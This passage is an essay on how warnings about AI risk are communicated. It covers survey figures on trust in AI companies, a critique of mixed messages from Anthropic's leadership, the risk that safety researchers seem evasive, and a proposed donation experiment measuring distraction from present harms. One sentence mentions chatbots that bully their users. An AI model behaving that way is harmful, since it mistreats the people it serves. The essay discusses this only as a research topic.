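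It also matters who is speaking. In the survey of 52,000 Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*. Trusting a company to make decisions is different from believing its warnings, and people might find a warning more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests. But company leaders can waste that advantage. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), complains that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed the subject when a television interviewer asked whether he really believed AI could kill all humans. Viewers who had also heard about Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% got two very different impressions from the same company within a few weeks.

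Soares is not neutral, but his complaint does point to a risk in Krakovna's approach. If safety researchers talk about bias and chatbots because those subjects are better received, and the public later learns that they were mainly afraid of extinction, people may feel tricked. Someone like Kush Varshney, who thinks chatbots that bully their users deserve attention in their own right, does not run this risk when he talks about them.

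Nobody seems to have directly tested how each way of speaking affects a speaker's credibility. Field came fairly close by randomly assigning AI experts one of four passages to read: a piece by Stuart Russell on the danger of misaligned AI, a vivid account of the near future, an older warning mostly about other technologies, or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. But with 111 respondents, each passage had only about 28 readers, too few to detect anything except a large effect.

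A better test would have the same speaker talk to some audiences about extinction, to others about present harms and to others about both, while a control group heard no talk. A month later, the researchers would ask the listeners how much they trusted the speaker, and give everyone $10 to divide among a charity that works on biased software, one that works on preventing an AI takeover and one unrelated to AI. If people who had heard about extinction gave less to the biased-software charity than the control group did, that would show the talk had distracted them from present harms. If they gave less to the unrelated charity instead, Mollick would have less reason to worry.
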